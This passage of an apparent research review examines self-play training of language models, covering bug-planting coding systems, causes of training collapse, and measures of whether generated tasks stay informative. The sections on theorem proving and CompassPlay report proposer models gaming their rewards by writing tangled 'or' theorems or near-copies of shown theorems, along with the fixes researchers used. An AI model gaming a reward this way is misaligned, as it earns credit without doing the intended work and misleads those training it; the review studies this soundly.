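| gpt-oss-20b | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 29.1 | 36.1 |

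The untrained model averaged 25.8%. Ordinary self-play added 3.3 points, and anchoring added another 7.0, a relative gain of 24% over ordinary self-play. Most of the gain from anchoring was on bugs written by models. On bugs written by people, it added only 1.3 points, or about two more repairs out of 127, which is surprisingly small for a method meant to make practice bugs more realistic.

Similar examples in the solver's practice don't seem to fully explain the large improvement, although the reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs. Adding the reference bugs to the solver's practice without the bonus for the proposer raised the average only to 29.5%, and the bonus alone gave 30.9%, so the large improvement needed both changes. The experiments cover individual functions, which are much easier to search than the whole repositories in self-play SWE-RL.

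### Help from a stronger model

Many planted bugs are too hard for the solver. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, gave Qwen3-Coder-30B four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs, and all four succeeded on three. Ordinary GRPO could learn only from the other 13, about a fifth of the total.

SWE-growth uses a stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B, as a teacher. The proposer plants bugs in repositories taken from 101 real software issues, and tests check both the bugs and the repairs. When the solver fails all four attempts but the teacher succeeds at least twice, the solver learns to imitate the teacher's repair. If the solver then tries again and succeeds some of the time, but less often than the teacher, SWE-growth uses the bug for reinforcement learning. The proposer earns a reward for writing a bug that is used in either kind of training.

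After first imitating the larger Kimi K3 and then completing two rounds of this training, the solver improved from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a relative gain of 14%. On TerminalBench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks that weren't in the training, it improved from 11.0% to 17.2%. That is a relative gain of 56%, mostly because the starting score was low.

Liang and colleagues also ran their own version of self-play SWE-RL, which reached 29.1% and 13.1%. It gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, far less than the 7.8 points in the original paper, but the starting models and training runs were very different, and the original used 512 processors. Adding the teacher's repairs to this version raised its scores to 29.9% and 14.7%. SWE-growth still scored 1.8 and 2.5 points higher, which is the best estimate of the benefit from how it chooses and rewards tasks.

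A teacher that is weaker than the solver overall can still provide useful examples for the particular bugs it solves. In a separate run, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained solver. The number of problems the solver got right still rose from 195 to 208 out of 688.

### Turning an airline's rules into lessons

Customer-service agents have to follow a company's rules as well as use its tools. GRADUS, a system by Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026), starts from the rules, tools and database of one simulated business. A strong model lists the conditions that lead to each possible result of an action. For example, whether an airline refunds a cancelled booking might depend on the ticket, the time since booking and the insurance.

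The model then combines these cases into harder ones. For example, a customer might change a booking in a way that affects whether they can cancel it later. A running list of covered cases helps the model find ones it has missed. Other instructions make the customer vague or pushy without changing what the agent should do.

For each case, the model writes a specific task and a sequence of correct actions. Another agent attempts the task in conversation with a simulated customer, without seeing the answer. Code replays both sets of actions from the same starting state and accepts the task if they produce the same result and follow the rules. Otherwise, a model decides whether to repair the task or look for a better solution. This step keeps hard tasks that other systems would throw away. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of those accepted in the first round and 83% of those recovered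 in the third.

The next table shows average success rates, in percent, on τ²-bench and on CAR-Bench, a test of voice assistants for cars.

| Model | τ²-bench | CAR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 59 | 47 |
| After imitation, tasks by Qwen3-235B | 76 | 62 |
| After imitation, tasks by Claude Opus 4.5 | 84 | 76 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 89 | 83 |
| Qwen3-235B itself | 64 | 52 |
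| Claude Opus 4.5 itself | 90 | 72 |

GRADUS's full method added 30 points on τ²-bench and 36 on CAR-Bench, or about 50% and 78% in relative terms. SPADE's gain for its own 30B model on τ²-bench was only 3.6 points, but SPADE had to prepare its model for unfamiliar tools. GRADUS trains on the same rules and tools that the benchmarks use, although it keeps the test tasks out of training. Its results are evidence that a model can become very good at one known job, but little evidence that the skill transfers to other jobs.

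GRADUS also isn't self-play, because the proposer is a separate, larger model that doesn't learn. The trained model still did better than the Qwen3-235B proposer on both benchmarks, partly because GRADUS makes several attempts at each task and keeps the good ones. Its choice of tasks also helped. With the same Opus proposer, amount of data and 8B student, GRADUS averaged 76% across both benchmarks, compared with 59% for the best of three other ways of generating tasks.

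### Compared with tasks that people prepared

Self-play SWE-RL has the most convincing comparison with human-prepared tasks. As a baseline, Wei and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same repositories with the same settings, but used issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. Learning to write bugs and getting a continuing supply of new ones both seem to have helped the model, so the individual bugs weren't necessarily better practice than the human-prepared tasks.

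Tool-R0 compares less favourably with training on curated data than the paper suggests. Acikgoz and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model on four curated datasets of between 4,000 and 210,000 examples. The best of these models averaged 46.1, 1.2 points below Tool-R0's recalculated score of 47.3. Tool-R0 led on only one of the five benchmarks, Seal-Tools, and two of the models trained on curated data had higher averages across the other four. The paper describes the curated runs as supervised fine-tuning, so Tool-R0's higher overall average may partly come from using reinforcement learning.

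The closest comparison for SWE-growth is SWE-MeM, which started from the same model, used thousands of source problems and scored 31.1% on SWE-bench Pro. SWE-growth scored 0.6 points higher, but this difference is too small to separate from chance because both scores varied by about 1.1 points between evaluation runs. However, SWE-growth used only 101 source issues, with help from its teacher.

The main experiments for the other four systems include no controlled comparison of this kind. Agent0 is compared mostly with other self-training systems, and GRADUS with other ways of generating tasks with a model. Choi and colleagues added reference bugs to the training of a solver with a fixed proposer, and the solver averaged 27.9%, but they don't report a run on human-written bugs alone. Search Self-Play allows only an indirect comparison. Search-R1-7B, which was trained on existing questions,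 scored 53.9 before any self-play, while the two ordinary 7B Qwen2.5 models reached 48.7 and 49.5 with self-play.

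## Why do some self-play runs collapse?

A self-play run can leave a model worse than it was before training. R-Zero's scores rose for a few rounds and then fell, and SPIRAL's model stopped writing out its reasoning when trained without a separate baseline for each player. Researchers have mostly tried to prevent such collapses by improving the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the data gate, which filters the generated problems, matters more than the reward.

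### Seven runs, with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write and solve problems similar to Absolute Zero's deduction problems, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. They varied the gate and both rewards.

Absolute Zero uses a program for training only if it gives the same output when the interpreter runs it twice. Without this check, any program the software can parse goes into training.

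The solver gives 16 answers to each problem. In some runs, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the interpreter's output. In others, its reward is the fraction of the 16 answers that agree with it, so if five answers are "8", each of those five gets 5/16 whether or not 8 is correct. The proposer's reward is the fraction of eight further attempts that fail. Those attempts are checked against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer claimed.

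The table gives accuracy after training for Python and for a small artificial language that the researchers built as a check. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | Correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Correct output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
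| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Correct output | Correct output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Correct output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Correct output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate improved greatly and every run without it ended below 1%. Tests on predicting inputs and writing code showed the same split. With the gate on, rewarding the solver for correct answers raised scores by only about four points more than rewarding it for agreeing with itself. The interpreter still helped in the agreement runs because it was used to select the programs.

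### Programs without a fixed answer

Surprisingly, a solver graded against the interpreter's output also collapsed. Pu and colleagues trace this to programs whose output varies between runs. For example, a Python program that turns a set of words into a list may return "cat, dog" on one run and "dog, cat" on the next, so a solver that understands the program perfectly can still be marked wrong. Without the gate, such programs fill the training pool and the reward stops being informative. An uninformative reward would explain a lack of progress more easily than a fall from 14% to below 1%.

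The small language cannot express such programs. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every expression that runs has exactly one answer. For example, with x = 3 and y = 2, MAX(x, MUL(y, y)) is always 4. The language therefore excludes some of the programs the gate would otherwise have to reject. Even with the gate off, the solvers graded against correct outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, but those graded on agreement still got much worse.

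This test used 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The ungated run that reached 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the gated runs at 0.60 to 0.63. The paper's claim that no reward prevents collapse without a gate holds for its Python runs but not for this language.

### Sixteen identical wrong answers

Agreement can collapse a model even when every problem has a definite answer. Suppose a program returns 7, but ten of the solver's 16 answers are 12. Four are 7, and the other two differ from everything else. GRPO turns the agreement rewards into these advantages:

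| Answer | Times given | Reward for each | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 10 | 0.625 | +0.75 |
| 7 (correct) | 4 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| Either of the others | 1 | 0.0625 | −1.82 |

The update makes 12 more probable and 7 less probable, so the next group will probably contain even more 12s. Eventually all 16 answers in a group are 12. Each then earns the full reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. The update is then almost zero too, and does little to make 7 more probable again.

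Pu and colleagues measured how far the solver's agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy. In the two ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, this gap reached about 1, the largest possible value, within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver's answers almost always agreed with each other and were almost always wrong.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The risk of reinforcing a wrong answer is greater on harder problems, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority is wrong much more often.

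None of this explains why the gate helps, because the gate checks only programs, and a valid program can still have a wrong majority answer. Pu and colleagues argue that ambiguous problems are the easiest to agree on, so these problems earn the highest rewards and draw the model into the trap.

### When the proposer knows the truth

Giving the proposer access to the correct outputs sped up the collapse in the ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement. This is the opposite of what we might expect, and Pu and colleagues call it the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver quickly settles on a shared answer.

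That is hard to reconcile with the claim that ambiguous problems are the easiest to agree on. Another possible reason is the proposer's reward. If the solver's answers are checked against correct outputs, the proposer gets the most reward when the solver is wrong, so it learns to find problems that the solver gets wrong, and rewarding agreement then strengthens those errors. If the answers are checked against the proposer's own claims, the proposer is less accurate at finding such problems, because some of the "failures" it is rewarded for are correct answers that contradict a false claim.

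The paradox may also be specific to Python. In the small language, the ungated agreement run did better when the proposer had the correct outputs, ending at 0.38 instead of 0.18. With the gate on, the same combination of rewards was stable in both languages.

### Letting some invalid programs through

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested one that admitted every valid program and a fixed share of the invalid ones, from 0% to 100%. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer's reward was based on its own claims.

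Admitting 5% of invalid programs gave an early sign of trouble: the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new output-prediction problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on new problems was still 0.651 when 20% were admitted, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

This failure was hard to see in a broader average that included other kinds of task. When the gate admitted 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training, and it fell below that starting value only when the gate admitted 70%. A researcher who compared the 40% run only with the untrained model would have missed the problem, which was clear from the strictly gated run's score of 0.619 on the same average.

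Training on a fixed set of problems seems to tolerate more errors than self-play. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, although a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles got worse when 50% or more were replaced. Pu and colleagues think self-play is more fragile because invalid problems also influence what the proposer writes next. The comparison is rough because Pu and colleagues rewarded their solver for agreement, while Rahman and colleagues rewarded their models for matching a label.

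Pu and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from noise early in training. They trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid programs. The model kept up with the strictly gated run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with the other run's 0.686. Oddly, the run that admitted 5% from the beginning finished at 0.668. Chance differences between runs may be large, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

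### A stable run that runs out of problems

A strict gate prevented collapse but didn't sustain improvement. In the run that used correct outputs for both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving.

Late in the strictly gated run of the leak experiment, only about 0.7% of the proposer's 128 proposals per step entered the training pool, or roughly one new problem per step. Loosening the gate to a leak of up to 20% didn't change this share, which rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the shortage came from requiring problems to suit the solver's level, and suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

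### Valid theorems that teach nothing

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found a different failure in a setting where invalid solutions cannot earn a reward. Their solver writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The goal was to prove as many theorems as possible from a set of 3,323. Most of the theorems were translated automatically from school and university mathematics.

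In each round, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B attempts every theorem eight times. For each theorem it has never proved, a proposer that started as the same model writes a related but simpler one for practice. The proposer's basic reward is the same as in Absolute Zero, except that the easiest 30% of theorems in each batch also earn nothing.

Over a long run, the proposer learned to exploit this reward by writing theorems with long, tangled conclusions of the form "A or B or C". Less than 10% of the original theorems had such conclusions, but over 80% of the proposer's did late in training, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times its normal length. An "or" statement is true if any one part is true, so adding parts may make a theorem confusing without requiring any new mathematics. The solver could prove these theorems some of the time, which earned the proposer a reward, and Lean correctly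 accepted the proofs. The proposer produced more usable practice than before, but the extra practice didn't help the solver with the original theorems.

### What the guide adds

Bailey and colleagues' remedy, called Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third copy of the model as a guide. The guide doesn't learn during self-play. It rates each new theorem for relevance to the unsolved one (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and redundant assumptions (0 or 1). Its score is

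guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

but never less than zero, and always zero if the complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is the guide score multiplied by the basic reward, which the system then rescales within each batch. Suppose a theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions. It scores 6, and if the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward before rescaling is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. An equally hard theorem with a string of unrelated alternatives earns nothing.

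With the guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to that of the original theorems, partly because the researchers wrote its rules after seeing what went wrong in a long trial run. The guide might not detect a new trick, since its rules were written for a known one.

Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of theorems each method would eventually prove with unlimited computation. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is small, since the fits vary by about 1.1 points, though the guided version was also ahead throughout training. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered much more. With neither the theorem nor the guide, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. *GASP* uses a similar idea for coding, with real problems that are hard for the model as the targets.

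A fixed proposer also did worse than both trained proposers that saw the unsolved theorems, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed one wrote.

The full method's estimated limit was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had also proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. That is impressive for a small model, but the larger one made only about 13,000 attempts in total and didn't train on these theorems.

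The solver can also cause a self-play run to stall. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its proofs became so uniform that it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on a given theorem. The proposer then received almost no reward and couldn't learn, and the run did no better than CISPO without self-play. Training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved at most half the time kept its attempts varied.

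### More ways to game a valid reward

*CompassPlay* (2026) used the same 3,323 theorems and found another trick, in which the proposer copies theorems it is shown. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one. The reward is higher when training on the new theorem would change the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the old one. This is meant to favour practice that builds a useful skill, but a copy of the old theorem gives the closest match. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies, and many differed only in the names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut the rate to below 0.5%.

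Checking that puzzles are solvable doesn't keep them at the right difficulty. *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a Stanford student project by Allen and Stäblein, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given ones, such as (26 − 4) × 2 = 44. A program rejected every puzzle without a solution. With large updates, the proposer, which writes the puzzles, drifted towards ones that were too easy. With small updates, it drifted towards ones that were too hard, and a software fault also left it without a reward on 71% of steps. Even with the fault fixed, the results were worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning. One tiny model and 50 test puzzles are weak evidence, but the drift in both directions shows that puzzles can be solvable and still be the wrong difficulty for training.

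### Whether the two accounts conflict

Pu et al. and Bailey et al. mostly describe different failures. In the ungated Python runs, the solver lost nearly all of its ability. In the theorem-proving run without a guide, the solver kept improving and beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the proposer's theorems became less useful. Lean also provides much of the filtering that a gate would, since a false statement has no proof and the solver learns only from accepted proofs. A gate can therefore be necessary for a stable run without being enough for a productive one. Pu et al.'s gated runs, which stopped improving, fit this view.

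They do disagree about what to improve. Pu and colleagues recommend working on the data pipeline instead of the reward, but a validity check would have accepted all the tangled theorems. A stricter check could reject them for being tangled, but it would then serve the same purpose as the guide. Pu and colleagues say the two methods could be combined. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses a validity filter and also selects problems by the solver's success rate.

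### Is a strict gate enough elsewhere?

The evidence that a strict gate prevents collapse under any reward comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, two narrow tasks and runs of at most 700 steps. Other work suggests that rewarding agreement can fail later in training even when the problems are sound. Rahman and colleagues rewarded majority answers on a fixed set of science problems that were all learnable for the model at the start. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output. Only models with extra mathematical training benefited from this reward.

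He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared many rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and when it fell depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched its correctness. So in Pu and colleagues' gated runs, the gate may have postponed the collapse, or Qwen3 may have been well suited to the task. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without correct labels works.

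The survey by Chen and colleagues generalizes the result into a rule that collapse is the default if either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails. That goes beyond the experiments, in which a gated solver did well with no correct answers in its reward. The rule also fits poorly with some systems that train on faulty material, such as Agent World Model. Most of its environments seem to have had bugs, yet models trained on them improved. Those bugs usually left the task possible, whereas a Python program with no fixed output has no correct answer for the solver to find.

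## Do the generated tasks stay informative as the agent improves?

Even when a self-play run avoids collapse, the agent can stop improving because it has little left to learn from the new tasks. In Pu and colleagues' stable runs, for example, fewer than 1% of the problems proposed late in training met the requirements for validity and difficulty. To check whether tasks stay useful, researchers have mainly counted the learnable ones, measured their variety, estimated how much new structure they contain, and tested the model on other problems.

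### Four measures that can disagree

In SPADE, Liu and colleagues count a game as learnable if the solver wins between 20% and 80% of its attempts. They have to measure this separately for each game because an average can be misleading. If the solver always wins half of its games and always loses the rest, its average success rate is 50%, but no game produces an update. SPADE's main run, with a 30-billion-parameter model, came fairly close to this. Between steps 150 and 250, the solver's average was 46%, but only 16% of the games were learnable.

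Even if every task is learnable, they may all practise the same thing. A common measure of variety, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. For a collection made up of groups of identical tasks, where q is each group's share of the total, it is

Vendi score = exp(−sum of q × log q)

Ten completely different tasks score 10, ten copies of one task score 1, and nine copies plus one different task score about 1.4. Real tasks usually resemble each other partly, so researchers compare embeddings of their text. A partial resemblance lowers the score less than an exact copy would.

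By this measure, even strong models write rather repetitive material when they have nothing to start from. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each. DeepSeek-V4's requests scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's 11.1. Prompting with a collection of existing instructions raised the score to as much as 29.1.

Tasks can be varied and have suitable success rates but still contain nothing to learn, as with guessing the outcomes of different kinds of coin toss. A third measure, epiplexity, is meant to estimate how much learnable structure the tasks contain. Researchers can also check whether scores on held-out tests keep rising. This matters most in practice, but a falling score doesn't identify the cause, and a rising one may partly reflect better-formatted answers.

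### Different words, same problem

R-Zero penalizes similarly worded questions. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied, but they became more repetitive.

The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds without penalty. It also compares only their wording. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles can share few words but need the same pair of equations.

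To measure repetition, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%.

With R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average reached 49.1 in the third round but fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to its starting score. Qwen3-8B-Base also declined after an early peak, but it finished at 53.1, about four points above where it started.

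Reusing old material can produce a similar slowdown. Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which two Qwen2.5-Math models repeatedly trained on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds improved the scores little or lowered them.

### Comparing questions by how to solve them

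R-Diverse is designed to close both gaps in R-Zero's penalty. A code model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, replacing details such as chickens with general variables. The system then compares embeddings of the programs instead of the wording of the questions. Even an incorrect program can be useful if its steps are roughly right.

The system also remembers questions from earlier rounds and subtracts a penalty from the proposer's reward:

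penalty = 0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

If a question has a similarity of 0.9 to the closest stored question and an average similarity of 0.35 to all of them, it gets a penalty of 0.25. This cancels half of the system's maximum reward for difficulty, which is 0.5. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, to keep it from losing earlier skills.

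With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Its average on the three general reasoning tests did not improve over those last two rounds, moving from 31.5 to 31.4.

Li and colleagues also tested the method without its memory, which gave a mathematics average of 49.6, and without its comparison of programs, which gave 50.5. Both are far above R-Zero's 42.9 after five rounds, so either part alone seems to prevent most of the decline. This supports the view that repetition caused much of it, though R-Zero's labels had also become less accurate from round to round.

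With R-Diverse, the share of late questions that duplicated earlier ones fell only from 59% to 53%, as measured with GPT-4o.

The questions' difficulty stayed close to its target. In each round, the solver from the previous round answered between 47% and 50.5% of the new questions correctly. These are averages over 200 questions, so they don't show how many of the questions were learnable. Accuracy on the fifth round's questions rose from 39% for the original model to 50.5% for the final solver, which is better evidence of progress.

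### Topics that drop out

In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) looked at which areas of mathematics a proposer covers. Mishra divided the roughly 12,500 problems in the MATH training set into 128 clusters of similar problems and assigned each generated question to the nearest cluster.

| Proposer | Clusters reached, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters |
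|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before training | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism, Mishra's method | 107 | 42.4% |

After R-Zero's training, the proposer's questions covered less of mathematics than the untrained model's did. More than a third of the trained proposer's questions fell into one cluster, almost all of them about dividing polynomials. A typical question is to find the smallest n for which 1 + x + … + xⁿ is divisible by a given polynomial. For the divisors x² + x + 1, x³ + x² + x + 1 and x⁴ + 1, the answers are 2, 3 and 7, and the same method finds all of them.

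Mishra gives five such questions as examples, and one has no answer. It asks when xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1, but this is not true for any positive integer n. A vote among the solver's attempts would still produce a label for it.

Prism gives the proposer a larger reward for questions in neglected clusters:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × rarity)

rarity = exp(−visits to this cluster ÷ average visits per cluster)

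The visit counts carry over between rounds but give more weight to recent questions. The bracket equals 6 for a cluster with no visits, about 2.8 for one with an average number of visits, and close to 1 for one with five times the average. The difficulty score is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree and zero below 50% or above 90%, so a question outside that range earns no reward, even on a rare topic. Prism also starts each round's proposer as a copy of the latest solver, instead of continuing to train the old proposer.

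After four rounds, Prism's model averaged 52.5 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero for this comparison, but five of the seven R-Zero scores match those in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places, so they may be published scores rather than results from a new run under the same conditions.

The evidence that wider coverage caused the gain is also fairly weak. On MATH-500, R-Zero scored 79.6 and Prism scored 81.0, a difference of about seven questions. The result depended on a constant in the reward formula, which was set to 5. Changing it to 1, 3 or 8 gave scores of 78.3, 79.8 and 78.8, two of which are below R-Zero's. Starting the proposer from the solver without the rarity reward also lowered the score slightly, to 79.1.

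Mishra points out that Prism uses the same embedding model to reward variety and to measure it. The cluster counts therefore show that the reward worked as intended, but another measure might show a smaller improvement in variety.

### How much is left to learn?

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play can continue only if each round's data contain more that the model can learn. They estimate how much the model can learn from the data using epiplexity, a measure from the theory of data compression.

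Suppose we want to store a collection of tasks as compactly as possible. We could store a model that predicts the text, together with corrections wherever it predicts badly:

total length = length of the model + length of the corrections

Epiplexity is the length of the model that best compresses the data, chosen from models within a given limit on size and computing time. The best model is the one with the smallest total when we add its own length to the length of the data encoded with it. Repetitive tasks have low epiplexity because a simple model can predict them. Random digits also have low epiplexity because a more complicated model wouldn't predict them any better. Epiplexity is high for tasks with complicated patterns that the learner can pick up.

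Nobody can search through all possible models, so the researchers train one model on the tasks and add up how much its predictions improve:

epiplexity ≈ sum over all tokens of (surprise at first sight − surprise after training)

Surprise is log₂(1 ÷ probability), measured in bits. If the model first gives a token a probability of 1/8 and later gives it 1/2, the token's surprise falls from 3 bits to 1, which adds 2 bits to the epiplexity. The result of a fair coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit before and after training, so it adds nothing. Epiplexity is therefore useful in the case that success rates can't detect. The researchers take the sum at the point in training where the estimated total length per token is smallest.

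Epiplexity depends on the learner as well as the tasks. In one experiment, the estimated epiplexity of the same data rose and then fell as researchers measured it with larger models.

### Rising rewards, unstable information

In another experiment, Liu, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Absolute Zero's method for nine rounds. The table shows selected results for abduction problems, in which the solver must find an input that gives a known output.

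| Round | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Epiplexity, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 48.8 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.73 | 49.2 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.78 | 162.5 |
| 5 | −0.36 | 0.85 | 50.2 |
| 8 | −0.46 | 0.91 | 183.3 |
| 9 | −0.46 | 0.94 | 49.2 |

The solver's reward rose steadily while the epiplexity fluctuated. The paper reports that rewards increased for all three kinds of problem, but the proposer's reward for abduction fell. That drop is expected, because the proposer earns less as its problems become easier for the solver. Under Absolute Zero's scoring, a solver reward of 0.94 means about 96% of answers were correct, so only a few of these problems can still have been learnable.

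Epiplexity was a poor measure of this loss of difficulty. It was highest in the eighth round, when the solver was getting about 94% of the problems right. High epiplexity means that a model can learn a lot by predicting the text of the tasks, which can be true even when it can already solve them.

The size of the jumps also raises doubts about the measurements. For induction problems, in which the solver writes a program, every value was either 76,000–77,000 bits or 459,000–474,000 bits, possibly because the total length was smallest after different numbers of passes through the data. A small change in the tasks could then change the estimate sixfold. Measuring the same tasks repeatedly would help show whether the tasks or the estimates were unstable.

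The researchers say the measure isn't yet widely validated and can't replace tests of accuracy. Their experiment shows that the solver's reward can rise while tasks become too easy, but it's much weaker evidence about how much information the tasks contain.

### SPADE's games over 400 steps

SPADE provides more direct evidence over a longer run. In the first 40 steps of the main 30B run, 16% of the games were learnable. This share was the same midway through training, then nearly doubled to 31% after step 340. By then, the solver's average success rate had risen from 30% to 62%.

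The late increase is encouraging because a fixed set of games would tend to become too easy as the solver improved. But even at the end, about two-thirds of the games were outside the learnable range.

The games also became less straightforward. The share of physics games whose opening text revealed the governing formula fell from 25% to 5%. The average number of different reward levels per game rose from 3.7 to 5.8, so more games gave credit for partial progress. The programs stayed at around 320 lines.

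Liu and colleagues attribute these changes to training the proposer, because its instructions stayed the same and the documents showed no trend. That is plausible, but the proposer also receives examples from its memory of earlier games, which change during the run. Training the solver also changes the proposer, because the two roles share weights.

The games were much more varied with the documents. The Vendi score divided by the number of games was 0.68 with them, equivalent to about 68 distinct games in every 100, and 0.04 without them. Late in the run without documents, the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Its memory may have encouraged this, since the proposer is supposed to write variations on games that seemed useful before.

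### Which parts of SPADE mattered?

The next table compares versions of SPADE with parts removed. The scores are averages over the eight reasoning tests used for SPADE's main results, taken from each run's best checkpoint.

| Run | Proposer trained | Documents | Memory | Best average | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 50.2 | – |
| Full SPADE | Yes | Yes | Yes | 58.3 | 303 |
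| Without documents | Yes | No | Yes | 53.5 | 111 |
| Without memory | Yes | Yes | No | 53.2 | 111 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | No | Yes | No | 53.0 | 175 |
| Without proposer training or memory | No | Yes | No | 40.5 | 271 |

Removing either the documents or the memory lowered the score by about five points. The average fell by about eight points on the four groups of program-generated puzzles and by about two on the other four tests.

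Scoring each version at its best checkpoint makes the weaker ones look better than they were by the end of training. The runs without documents or memory peaked around step 111 and later fell below the untrained model on some tests. The maze repetitions came long after the checkpoint that scored 53.5, so that score doesn't reflect any harm they did.

The last two rows each change more than one thing. The GPT-5.5 run uses a stronger model as the proposer, keeps the games fixed and has no memory. It did worse than full SPADE, but the result doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

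The run in the final row lacks both the proposer's training and its memory, so comparing it with full SPADE can't separate their effects. The run that lacked only memory is a more useful comparison, because the two differ only in whether the proposer was trained. The scores are 53.2 and 40.5, a difference of 12.7 points.

The drop to 40.5 probably overstates how much a proposer normally needs training. The model's initial games weren't harmful, since practising on a fixed pool of games it wrote before training had slightly raised its average. In the run that fell, the model kept writing new games while being trained only as a solver. That training may have damaged its ability to write games, and there was no proposer reward to correct the problem.

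That run is also the clearest case of variety without improvement. Documents kept the games' subjects varied but didn't ensure that the games were useful practice. The run's Vendi score per game was 0.70, slightly higher than full SPADE's, but the model finished almost ten points below where it started.

Liu and colleagues also limited the proposer to two of the usual six skills. The average reached only 53.7, but the best checkpoint was at step 399, the end of the run. The model learned less from the narrower curriculum, but there was no sign that the useful games had run out.

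### Separate proposers and solvers

Documents bring in new material, and a memory of old tasks can discourage repetition. Training several proposers and solvers separately can also help, because they are less likely to settle into the same patterns. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on Absolute Zero's Python problems.

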